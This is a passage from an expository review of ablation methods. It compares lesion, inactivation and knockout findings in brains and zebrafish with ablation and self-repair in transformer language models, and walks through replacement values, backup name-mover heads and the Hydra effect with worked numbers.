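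Ablation does better on transformers compiled from known programs than it did on the chip. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports tests of three automatic methods that use ablation to find the connections a task needs. On two small tasks, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it. When the two kinds differed, the methods did not fully recover it. Even though the researchers knew the whole program, at least one connection belonged to the circuit or not depending on what they replaced its signal with.

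## How brains and genomes hide the effect of a loss

The surviving parts of a brain or a cell change after a loss, unlike the transistors of the 6502. The effect an experimenter sees therefore depends on how sudden the loss was, how long ago it happened, and what else is missing.

### Effects at a distance

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow held that a wound in one part of the brain temporarily depresses intact parts connected to it, an effect he called diaschisis. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient*, he first used the term in 1902 and kept revising the idea until 1914. Brain scans have since confirmed such effects. After a stroke on one side of the brain, for example, blood flow and metabolism may fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum. Estimates of how many stroke patients have diaschisis vary widely. *Prevalence and Imaging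 Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* attributes this partly to differences in when researchers scan and what they count as diaschisis.

If von Monakow was right, an experimenter who tests an animal soon after the damage may credit the missing region with work that other regions do. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this in rats and songbirds. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Earlier work had found that rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into a smaller part of the motor cortex, all five rats did much worse. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of the rats, and ten days later it performed the task as it had before.

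An experimenter who had only the drug result would have concluded that the motor cortex stores or carries out the skill. The permanent lesion is evidence against that, but it could wrongly suggest that the motor cortex has no role at all, when rats need it to learn the skill.

A zebra finch's song depends on a brain region called HVC, which seems to generate the song's timing and receives excitation from another region, Nif. Five finches that had lost Nif on both sides sang normally when they started singing again two days later. Five others were injected with the drug muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC does not explain the babbling.

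To find out what happens in the missing two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In four of eleven birds they destroyed more than 80 per cent of it. Activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 95 per cent of the lost activity was back after ten hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang as before. The more of Nif a bird had lost, the more its HVC activity changed, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the change, rather than the current itself.

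Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery with a model in which HVC is a chain of neurons, each group setting off the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and that it gets 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif:

- With Nif, the input is 11 and the song runs to the end.
- Just after Nif is gone, the input is 8 and the song breaks off.
- Neurons that have been too quiet become more excitable. Once the threshold has fallen to 8, the song runs to the end again.

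The chain held the order of the syllables throughout. The model predicts that songs will break off early and run slowly until the neurons adjust. The birds' songs did both, although other mechanisms could produce the same result.

Otchy and colleagues call a region instructive if it supplies information a behaviour needs, and permissive if it supplies none of that information but the behaviour stops without it. On their account, Nif is permissive for an adult bird's song, much as the fuse is for the kitchen lights.

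Recovery alone doesn't prove this. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* points out, an animal may recover because the missing region was never directly involved or because another region took over. Relearning is unlikely in the finches, since the birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing at all for two days and then sang their old songs. But HVC had to change before the birds could sing without Nif, so we also can't conclude that Nif does nothing while a healthy bird sings.

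### A second lesion that restores an ability

After a lesion removed visual cortex, Sprague's cats stopped turning towards objects on one side, which made the cortex look necessary for this behaviour. The cats recovered after a second lesion, to the superior colliculus. Neuroscientists now call this recovery the Sprague effect.

Lomber and Payne (1996), in *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, produced a reversible version with cooling, a technique Mitchell had tried without success in the 1860s. When they cooled a patch of visual cortex on one side, the cat ignored objects on the opposite side. When they also cooled the matching patch in the other hemisphere, most of the neglect disappeared. Cooling one colliculus and then both had the same effects. So a cat can turn towards an object on the right while the left patch is inactive, as long as the right patch is inactive too. Lomber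 and Payne attribute the neglect to an imbalance between the hemispheres. They still regard both structures as essential for normal orienting, which fits the incomplete reversal.

The effect also occurs with old, seemingly permanent damage. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* (2002) describes two cats that had lost all the adjoining visual areas of one hemisphere and remained blind on the opposite side. Cooling the patch in the intact hemisphere restored their orienting to almost normal, while cooling neighbouring areas had no effect. The cats' brains could still produce turns towards objects on the blind side, but not while the intact hemisphere worked normally.

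Even the lesion that restores the ability is easy to misinterpret. *Seeing without a Scene* concludes that Sprague's damage to the colliculus restored orienting because it cut fibres passing through from another midbrain structure, the substantia nigra, that inhibit the colliculus on the opposite side. The review rejects many researchers' view that the damaged colliculus had itself been inhibiting the other one, because killing its cells with ibotenic acid, which spares passing fibres, did not restore orienting. In 1990 Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague reported that killing cells in the substantia nigra did restore it.

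The question may still be open, because cooling only the upper layers of the colliculus restored orienting in a third cat in the 2002 study, which is hard to explain if the colliculus's cells play no part. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function* (Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues, 2019) still lists inhibition between the two colliculi as the most prominent explanation. Evidence in people is thin, but *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour whose neglect of the left side went away after signs of damage to the colliculus on the side opposite the original injury.

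Young, Hilgetag and Scannell, in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), asked how often effects at a distance would mislead an experimenter. They simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and calculated how much activity fell elsewhere. They applied each of the usual rules for inferring function from lesions. Every rule, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

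Double dissociation can mislead an experimenter about where functions are located. Suppose region B1 performs task 1 but needs a steady signal from A1 to work, and region B2 performs task 2 but needs a steady signal from A2. Destroying A1 abolishes only task 1, and destroying A2 abolishes only task 2. The experimenter would be right to infer that the tasks depend on separate processes, but wrong to locate those processes in A1 and A2.

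Young and colleagues could still work out from lesions which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network that reproduced the Sprague effect. Their formal method also required knowledge of the connections, which most lesion studies lack. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) argue that, strictly, an experimenter needs results for every combination of damaged and intact regions. Eight regions in one hemisphere have 256 combinations. Zavaglia and colleagues had 77 sets of left-sided lesion data and had to estimate the missing scores with a statistical model.

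### Different structures, one job

In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function or produce the same result. In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter sequences can stand for the same amino acid. Degenerate parts are harder to discover than duplicates because their structure does not show that one can substitute for another, and the substitute may have a different main job.

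Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to brain damage in 2002. If either of two systems is enough for a task, patients who lose only one can still do the task, and a researcher may conclude that neither system is involved.

*Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes an experiment by Mohler and Wurtz that comes close to this. They worked with monkeys and the two structures that matter in the Sprague effect:

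| Lesion | Detecting a spot of light |
|---|---|
| superior colliculus | no deficit |
| primary visual cortex | lost at first, recovered after a month or two |
| both | lost completely where the two lesions overlapped |

The combined lesion shows that the colliculus helped the monkeys see after they lost the visual cortex. Someone who saw only the results of the colliculus lesion would conclude that the colliculus plays no part in detecting spots. Someone who first tested the monkeys two months after the cortical lesion would conclude the same about the visual cortex.

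It doesn't show that the colliculus could do this work before the injury. If either system had been sufficient from the start, losing the other should have had no effect, but these monkeys were blind to the spots for weeks. The colliculus, or whatever uses its signals, probably had to change first. *Methods matter* reports that animals soon recover voluntary eye movements after losing either the colliculus or the frontal eye field, an area of cortex that also controls the eyes, but not after losing both. The brief deficit after losing one suggests that the remaining route needed time to adjust there too.

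Degeneracy also occurs between individuals. A small network of neurons sets the rhythm of the stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder's group built two models of that network with quite different ion channel and synapse properties, and both produced the same firing pattern. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings from real animals also show matching rhythms although the underlying properties vary. The same damage could therefore have different effects in two animals that behaved identically beforehand, which is a reason to doubt Caramazza's assumption that the two patients in a double dissociation started out alike.

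### Missing genes that nobody misses

Geneticists have two ways of disabling a gene to find out what it does. A knockout alters the DNA so that the organism cannot make the working protein. A knockdown leaves the DNA alone and interferes with the messenger RNA, the copy of the gene from which the cell makes the protein. In zebrafish, a knockout often does less harm than a knockdown, even though it is permanent and usually more complete.

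In 2015, Andrea Rossi and colleagues investigated such a case in *egfl7*, a gene that helps blood vessels form. Knockdown embryos had serious vessel defects, while most knockout embryos looked normal. A geneticist who had seen only the knockouts would have concluded that vessels don't need the gene.

To test whether the knockdown reagent, a synthetic molecule called a morpholino, was simply toxic, Rossi and colleagues injected it into fish whose *egfl7* gene was already knocked out. A general poison should harm those fish as much as any others, but they were less sensitive to it. The knockouts also made more of certain related proteins, the emilins, while the knockdown fish did not. When the researchers gave knockdown embryos extra emilin RNA, their vessels improved. This last result is the most persuasive, because it shows that the extra proteins can make up for the missing one. This is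 called genetic compensation. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) traces the first report of it after a knockout to yeast in 1969.

*tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports a similar result for another zebrafish gene. Knockdown had caused defects, but fish with a two-letter deletion that introduced an early stop signal in the gene grew up with normal vessels. When the researchers injected the knockdown reagent into these knockout fish, the knockouts' arteries grew significantly longer than those of injected fish with a working copy of the gene.

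The way cells treat faulty RNA explains why knockouts can compensate for a lost gene when knockdowns don't. Many mutations leave the cell producing messenger RNA with a stop signal in the wrong place. The cell destroys this RNA, and according to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, this sets off a process that makes related genes more active. A morpholino knockdown typically blocks the RNA without triggering that process. In 2019 Didier Stainier's laboratory tested the explanation with knockouts that produced no RNA from the gene. The related genes did not become more active, and the fish had worse defects than knockouts that produced the faulty RNA.

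A harmless knockout doesn't always mean that another gene has become more active. Zebrafish have two similar muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Artificially raising the activity of *smyd1a* repairs the muscles of fish that lack *smyd1b*, but according to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, *smyd1a* does not become more active on its own when *smyd1b* is missing. Increased activity in other genes also doesn't prove that they are compensating. *Facing the Challenges of Neuropeptide Gene Knockouts* discusses zebrafish that lack three genes for brain hormones involved in reproduction but are still fertile. In these fish, three other genes that may stimulate reproduction were between 1.2 and 2.7 times as active as usual. To show that this kept the fish fertile, someone would have to prevent the increase and see whether fertility fell.

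In the finches, the permanent lesion was more accurate than sudden silencing, which made Nif look responsible for a song that HVC could produce alone. In the fish, the temporary knockdown was more accurate, because it revealed a function of *egfl7* that the permanent knockout hid.

### Changing afterwards and responding at once

Most of the compensation described above requires the surviving parts to change, which takes time. HVC took hours to regain its activity, and Mohler and Wurtz's monkeys took a month or more to see the spots again. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, finches took 30 to 90 days to recover their songs after researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, and some activity there was still abnormal afterwards.

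Brains can also respond to a loss immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues marked the 6 per cent of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active while mice were in a place they associated with cocaine. When the researchers silenced those cells with light, other cells that had been quiet in that place became active straight away.

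A trained language model can respond to an ablation only immediately. Its weights stay fixed during the experiment, so no component becomes more excitable overnight, and running the damaged model a month later gives the same result. Later components sometimes make up for a missing attention head, but they do so within a single pass through the layers, using the weights they already had. Mitchell's pigeon may have recovered by learning, whereas the model's ability to compensate must have existed before the ablation, even if the intact model never used it.

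## What is put in place of the removed component

The effect of an ablation on a model's later components depends on what replaces the missing output. A surgeon can remove tissue and leave a gap, but the later components of a transformer always receive some numbers and compute something from them, even if they are all zeros.

### Five replacement values

Consider the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which a language model should continue with "are" rather than "is". To ablate a component on this prompt, researchers usually overwrite its output in one of five ways:

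- Zero ablation writes zeros, which removes everything the component contributed.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever stays the same.
- Resampling writes the component's output from another prompt, picked at random. This removes information about the current prompt but adds information about the other one.
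- Counterfactual ablation writes the output from a matched prompt with the opposite answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". This reverses whatever depends on the difference between the two prompts and leaves the rest alone.
- Optimal ablation writes the constant that does the least harm to the model's performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed this method.

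Suppose a component outputs 4 for a singular subject and 6 for a plural one, which is 5 plus or minus 1. The next component computes max(0, input − 3), so it outputs 1 or 3. Two tasks use the result. The verb task answers "are" if the result is above 2 and "is" otherwise. The quotation task, which closes any open quotation, only needs the result to be at least 1, so the difference between 1 and 3 doesn't affect it.

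| Replacement | Next component reads | Its output | Verb task | Quotation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 | always right | works |
| zero | 0 | 0 | always "is" | fails |
| mean | 5 | 2 | always "is" | works |
| resampled | 4 or 6 at random | 1 or 3 at random | right half the time | works |
| counterfactual | 6 for 4, 4 for 6 | 3 for 1, 1 for 3 | always wrong | works |

An experimenter who set the component to zero would see both tasks suffer, and might conclude that it handles quotations as well as singular and plural. The quotation task does need the 5, but the 5 is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information about quotations. Replacing the component's value with its mean keeps the 5 and removes only the distinction between 4 and 6. Zero is a neutral replacement only for a component whose values centre on zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this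 point by treating each replacement value as a dose of the component's signal.

The best constant in this example is also 5, if harm means the average squared error in the next component's output. The best constant would differ from the mean if the first component's outputs were 1 and 7, which would make the next component output 0 and 4 respectively. Replacing the first component's output with the mean, 4, would make the next component output 1, for an average squared error of 5. A constant of 5 would make it output 2 and lower the error to 4.

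*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, reports that the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces their contribution.

### Deciding what belongs to the task

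One of the compiled transformers in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* has a counterpart to the steady 5. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its attention heads has a connection from the input that it uses only to get each character's position. The positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing destroys the information, so the connection is counted as part of the circuit. Both results are correct, and the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

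Researchers who ablate parts of a trained model must also choose what to put in their place. The language model GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task, which they called indirect object identification. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with mean values, it still produced 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference between the two names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that resampled values gave consistently lower scores than means, and that averaging over more prompts raised the score. Ablating single connections instead of whole components pushed the typical score well above 100 per cent. The paper recommends zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to name a person at all, and means for those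 who want only the choice between the two names.

### States the model never met in training

Training adjusts each component to work with the outputs that the other components produce. A replacement value can put later components into a state that never occurred in training, so they may not behave sensibly. If performance then falls, the experimenter can't tell whether the model lost information it needed or later components malfunctioned. If they malfunctioned, attributing the fall to the loss of the removed component's function would be a false localization. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises this out-of-distribution objection against zeroing in particular, because a model's activations are seldom zero.

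The objection also applies to mean ablation. In the example, the component outputs 4 or 6 and never 5. Suppose another component takes this output as its input and computes max(0, 1 − |input − 5|). In the intact model it always outputs 0, but mean ablation sets its input to 5, which makes it output 1. If that output disrupted an unrelated task, the symptom would have the same kind of cause as the howl of Gregory's radio.

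Hanna and colleagues are only partly right that taking the value from another prompt avoids the problem. The component really does produce each inserted value, but the combination with the other components' outputs may be new, as when one head's output indicates that the prompt is about France and another's indicates Italy. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the model needed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce unnatural states, which may be harmless or may change what the experiment appears to show.

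An intervention that gives the expected answer can still mislead, because the replacement can have its effect through a parallel pathway that is dormant in the intact model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) attributes this finding to Makelov and colleagues and notes that other researchers dispute how common the effect is. The paper uses cases where the right verdict is known to score methods for detecting harmful interventions.

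### Outliers in the "language network"

Hanna and colleagues apply the objection to two earlier attempts to find a language network in a model, like the brain regions that respond specifically to language. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Zeroing those neurons harmed the model's performance, and they took this as evidence that the neurons formed such a network.

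Some neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences tends to find them. A 10 per cent change in a neuron with a value of 20 is a change of 2, which is more than an ordinary neuron changes when it goes from 0 to 1. Damaging these outliers does serious harm whatever the task. Hanna and colleagues point out that even storing their values less precisely is disastrous for a model's performance. The experiment may therefore have found outliers rather than a language network.

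Zeroing large values can also affect everything else in the model, because transformers divide the residual stream vector by its overall size before passing it to each component. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers, of which ten are 20 and the rest are 1. Zeroing the ten reduces the vector's length from about 71 to about 31, so each remaining number is more than twice as large as before when it reaches the next component.

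The way the neurons were selected weakens this criticism. Hanna and colleagues say they selected the neurons that differed most significantly. A significance test divides a difference by how much the values vary, so large values alone would not put a neuron at the top of the list. Researchers could test the criticism directly by zeroing outliers that respond equally to sentences and non-words, or by replacing the selected neurons' outputs with their means.

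The other study, by Zhang and colleagues, described a "core linguistic region" of weights. Setting these weights to zero harmed the model's abilities in many languages. The criticism is stronger here because the researchers did not check whether other abilities suffered less, so the region might matter for everything the model does.

### The constant that does least harm

Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component, with everything else in the model held fixed. If two replacements both withhold all information about the prompt and one does more damage, the extra damage must come from the replacement itself, not from the missing information. They conclude that the right measure is the damage done by the least damaging replacement.

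A random replacement that does not depend on the prompt cannot do less expected damage than the best constant. Its expected damage is an average of the damage from each value it might insert, and an average is never lower than the smallest number in it.

No formula gives the best constant, so researchers search for it with gradient descent. They start from the mean and repeatedly change the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 such steps for each component.

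Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's indirect object task, ablating one head or MLP layer at a time. For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant. Resampling did five to six times as much, and the mean did three times as much. By their argument, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zeros rather than from the missing information. Zeroing also changed which components seemed most important. Its ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual values, compared with 0.91 for optimal ablation.

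Counterfactual values are a reasonable standard for comparison because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, which limits contradictions. But they can also give the model information it could use, and suitable pairs are hard to construct for many tasks. Optimal ablation needs no pairs, but it still inserts a constant, and Li and Janson accept that every possible constant may convey some false information. It is also unsuitable for testing whether a model needs a steady contribution such as the 5 in the example, because the search can put the 5 back.

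### How far the conclusions change

The choice of replacement seems to matter most when researchers replace nearly the whole model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and identified the components that contributed most to each prediction. He then either replaced those components or kept only them and replaced everything else:

| Replacement | Prediction changed after replacing the circuit | Prediction survived with only the circuit kept |
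|---|---|---|
| zero | 81% | 33% |
| mean | 74% | 5% |
| resampled | 75% | 3% |

All three methods show that the predictions depend on these components, but they give different results on whether the components are enough by themselves. Oskin argues that zeroing makes the circuit look better than it is. Most of what a model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it goes on to predict. Suppose the circuit adds 6 to that score and everything else subtracts 4. If the circuit's own output stays the same, zeroing everything else raises the score from 2 to 6, while replacing everything else with mean values would keep much of the subtraction.

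In other experiments, the choice between zero ablation and mean ablation made little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated the circuits for six tasks in five models and measured the drop in accuracy on each task. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.86 in the main comparison, but the conclusions were the same.

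Sometimes the direction of a result survives and its size does not. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated the neurons that mattered most for one task and tested a model with 32 billion parameters on other tasks. Ablating neurons for language tasks had these effects:

| Replacement | Fall on other language tasks | Fall on reasoning tasks | Ratio |
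|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual | 19.6 points | 0.4 points | 49 |
| mean | 6.2 points | 0.6 points | 10 |
| zero | 8.5 points | 0.7 points | 12 |

Every method supports the claim that these neurons matter more for language than for reasoning, but whether they matter 49 times as much depends on the replacement value. Han and colleagues attribute the larger falls to the counterfactual values being "actively misleading", since they push the model towards the wrong answer instead of leaving it to guess. Their way of choosing the neurons may also have contributed, because it estimated the effect of this same replacement.

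Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five small models and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They accept that zeroing can create unfamiliar states, so they treat each lesion as a "controlled stress test" that does not reveal a component's normal function. Setting the weights to their average values gave similar results.

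The replacement value can also change which method for finding important components looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods did well when researchers swapped values between prompts, but much worse under zero ablation.

### Disabling a part and training without it

In machine learning, "ablation" can also mean training a new model without a component and comparing it with the full version. This shows how well a model can perform when its other weights can compensate during training, rather than what an existing model relies on, which is tested by disabling a component after training.

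In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) disabled parts of a trained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Six of its layers use full attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, and eighteen use linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a running summary. Disabling the six full-attention layers reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48 to 21 per cent, but so did disabling six layers at random. Both scores are close to chance, so accuracy could hardly have shown whether full attention is especially important.

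The researchers also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It was 7.6 in the intact model and 625 without the full-attention layers, and it averaged 41,154 across five trials that each removed six random layers. Borobia and colleagues urge caution about that average because one trial removed the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing random layers did less damage on average in those trials than removing the full-attention layers.

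These results don't show how a model would perform if it had fewer full-attention layers from the start. Borobia and colleagues cite another group that trained 72 models with different mixtures of full-attention and linear-attention layers. One full-attention layer for every three to six linear-attention layers was enough to match an ordinary transformer at recalling information from its input. Training a model without a component is more like raising a zebrafish without a gene than like injuring an adult brain. Even if the new model performs well, the component may still have been important in the old one, because other parts of the new model may have learned to perform its function.

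## How compensation in language models was found and measured

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to find every attention head that GPT-2 small uses to complete one kind of sentence. To check whether they had missed any, they ablated the heads that seemed to produce the answer. The model's preference for the right answer hardly weakened, because other heads made up for the loss.

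### The name movers and their backups

The task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could find the answer by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that correspond roughly to these steps:

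- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Three name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The three name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference of any heads. When given the vector for a name, each put that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also pick out names but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads limit the penalty during training when the model's prediction is wrong.

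If the model works by detecting repeated names, a text that repeats both names should cause it to make more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary made GPT-2 small rank "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with average values from sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They identified the eight heads that now had the strongest direct effect on the damaged model's output and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the subject.

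Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation on a single sentence pattern, using zeros instead of averages. The logit difference fell by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. One of the backups, head 6 in layer 10, added 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the ablation.

The backups show that a circuit can match a model's normal behaviour and still leave out heads that matter after damage. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, each sufficient alone. A circuit containing only one route matches the intact model, but if that route is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model still reaches the answer. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. Removing whole groups of heads, such as the name movers, affected both similarly.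 But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though its 26 heads included the backups.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

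In "The Hydra Effect" (2023), McGrath and colleagues gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the score of the model's preferred token, and the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output.

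To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 together. The attention heads of layer 20 then raised the preferred token's score much more than before, while the effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's score, lowered it less. Both changes restored part of the score.

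They then ablated each layer in turn on every prompt, plotted the compensation against the direct effect and fitted a straight line. The slope is the share of the loss that later components restored, which was about 70 per cent in the middle layers. Beyond layer 13 the slope was always below 1, so compensation was incomplete.

McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation at layer 23 explained 92 per cent of the variance. This figure measures how closely the points follow the line, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If losses of 1, 2 and 3 led to gains of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the line would explain all the variance, although the model would have recovered only 70 per cent of each loss.

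### A formula for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used the comparison of direct and total effects to measure compensation for single heads. They looked at effects on the correct token's logit, but the method works the same way for a logit difference.

Because the components' outputs add up, the logit difference is the head's direct effect plus the contributions of everything else. After an ablation:

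change in logit difference = change in head's direct effect + change in everything else

Only components after the head can respond to its loss, so the last term is what they supplied:

self-repair = change in logit difference − change in head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the logit difference. If ablating the head removes all of this effect but lowers the logit difference by only 1.2, self-repair is −1.2 − (−2.0) = 0.8, or 40 per cent of the direct effect.

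Gong and colleagues report the contributions needed to apply the formula to the name movers:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Total | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

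Self-repair is −0.284 − (−2.519) = 2.235, or 89 per cent of the loss. The backups supplied about half of this compensation, and the remaining heads, which include the two negative name movers, supplied the other half. These shares come from Gong and colleagues' own figures, although Gong and colleagues credit the backups with the compensation.

The backups' response affects the output. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is less than the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because later heads also compensated for part of this second loss.

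### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives only a net result. Suppose that after an ablation some heads raise the logit difference by a total of 1.3, while others that relied on the ablated head lower it by 0.5. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.8, the same as if one backup head had added 0.8 and nothing else had changed.

The formula also covers only the head's direct effect, although some heads affect the output mainly through later heads. When Gong and colleagues ablated the S-inhibition heads, which work mainly by steering the name movers, the logit difference fell by 1.31. If the S-inhibition heads' direct effect were zero, the formula would give a self-repair of −1.31. The result would be negative even if other heads had taken over half of the steering and prevented a larger loss. Rushing and Nanda recommend treating a negative result for a helpful head as damage to later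 components rather than as self-repair.

The further a component is from the output, the less reliably its direct effect indicates what it does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

An ablation can appear to cause self-repair even when no later component responds. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller. The model divides that vector by its size, so a smaller vector raises the scores that the remaining components produce. Rushing and Nanda measured this kind of self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no head or MLP layer comes after them.

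In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) count this rescaling separately. They zeroed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the answer and measured a total repair of 0.97. Heads that normally lower the answer's score supplied 0.32 by lowering it less, and the remaining heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for the rescaling.

The replacement value also affects the calculation. Zeroing a head removes its direct effect completely. The head's output on an unrelated text usually has a direct effect close to zero, so researchers who substitute it often treat the whole direct effect as lost. But if the replacement preserves 0.5 of a direct effect of 2.0, the loss is 1.5. If the logit difference falls by the same 1.2, self-repair is 0.3 rather than 0.8. McGrath and colleagues found that results varied widely between replacements, so they averaged over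 15 replacements for each prompt.

Percentages are especially easy to misread when some direct effects are tiny. Consider two tokens:

| | Direct effect lost | Self-repair | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Token B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000% |

The two percentages average 520 per cent, although later components restored only 0.9 of the 2.01 lost, or 45 per cent. Rushing and Nanda ran into extreme values like these, and for one of their estimates they kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each percentage at 100. Capping alone would change the average in the table to 70 per cent, so a figure for "the share repaired" means little unless the researcher explains how it was calculated.

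### Single heads on ordinary text

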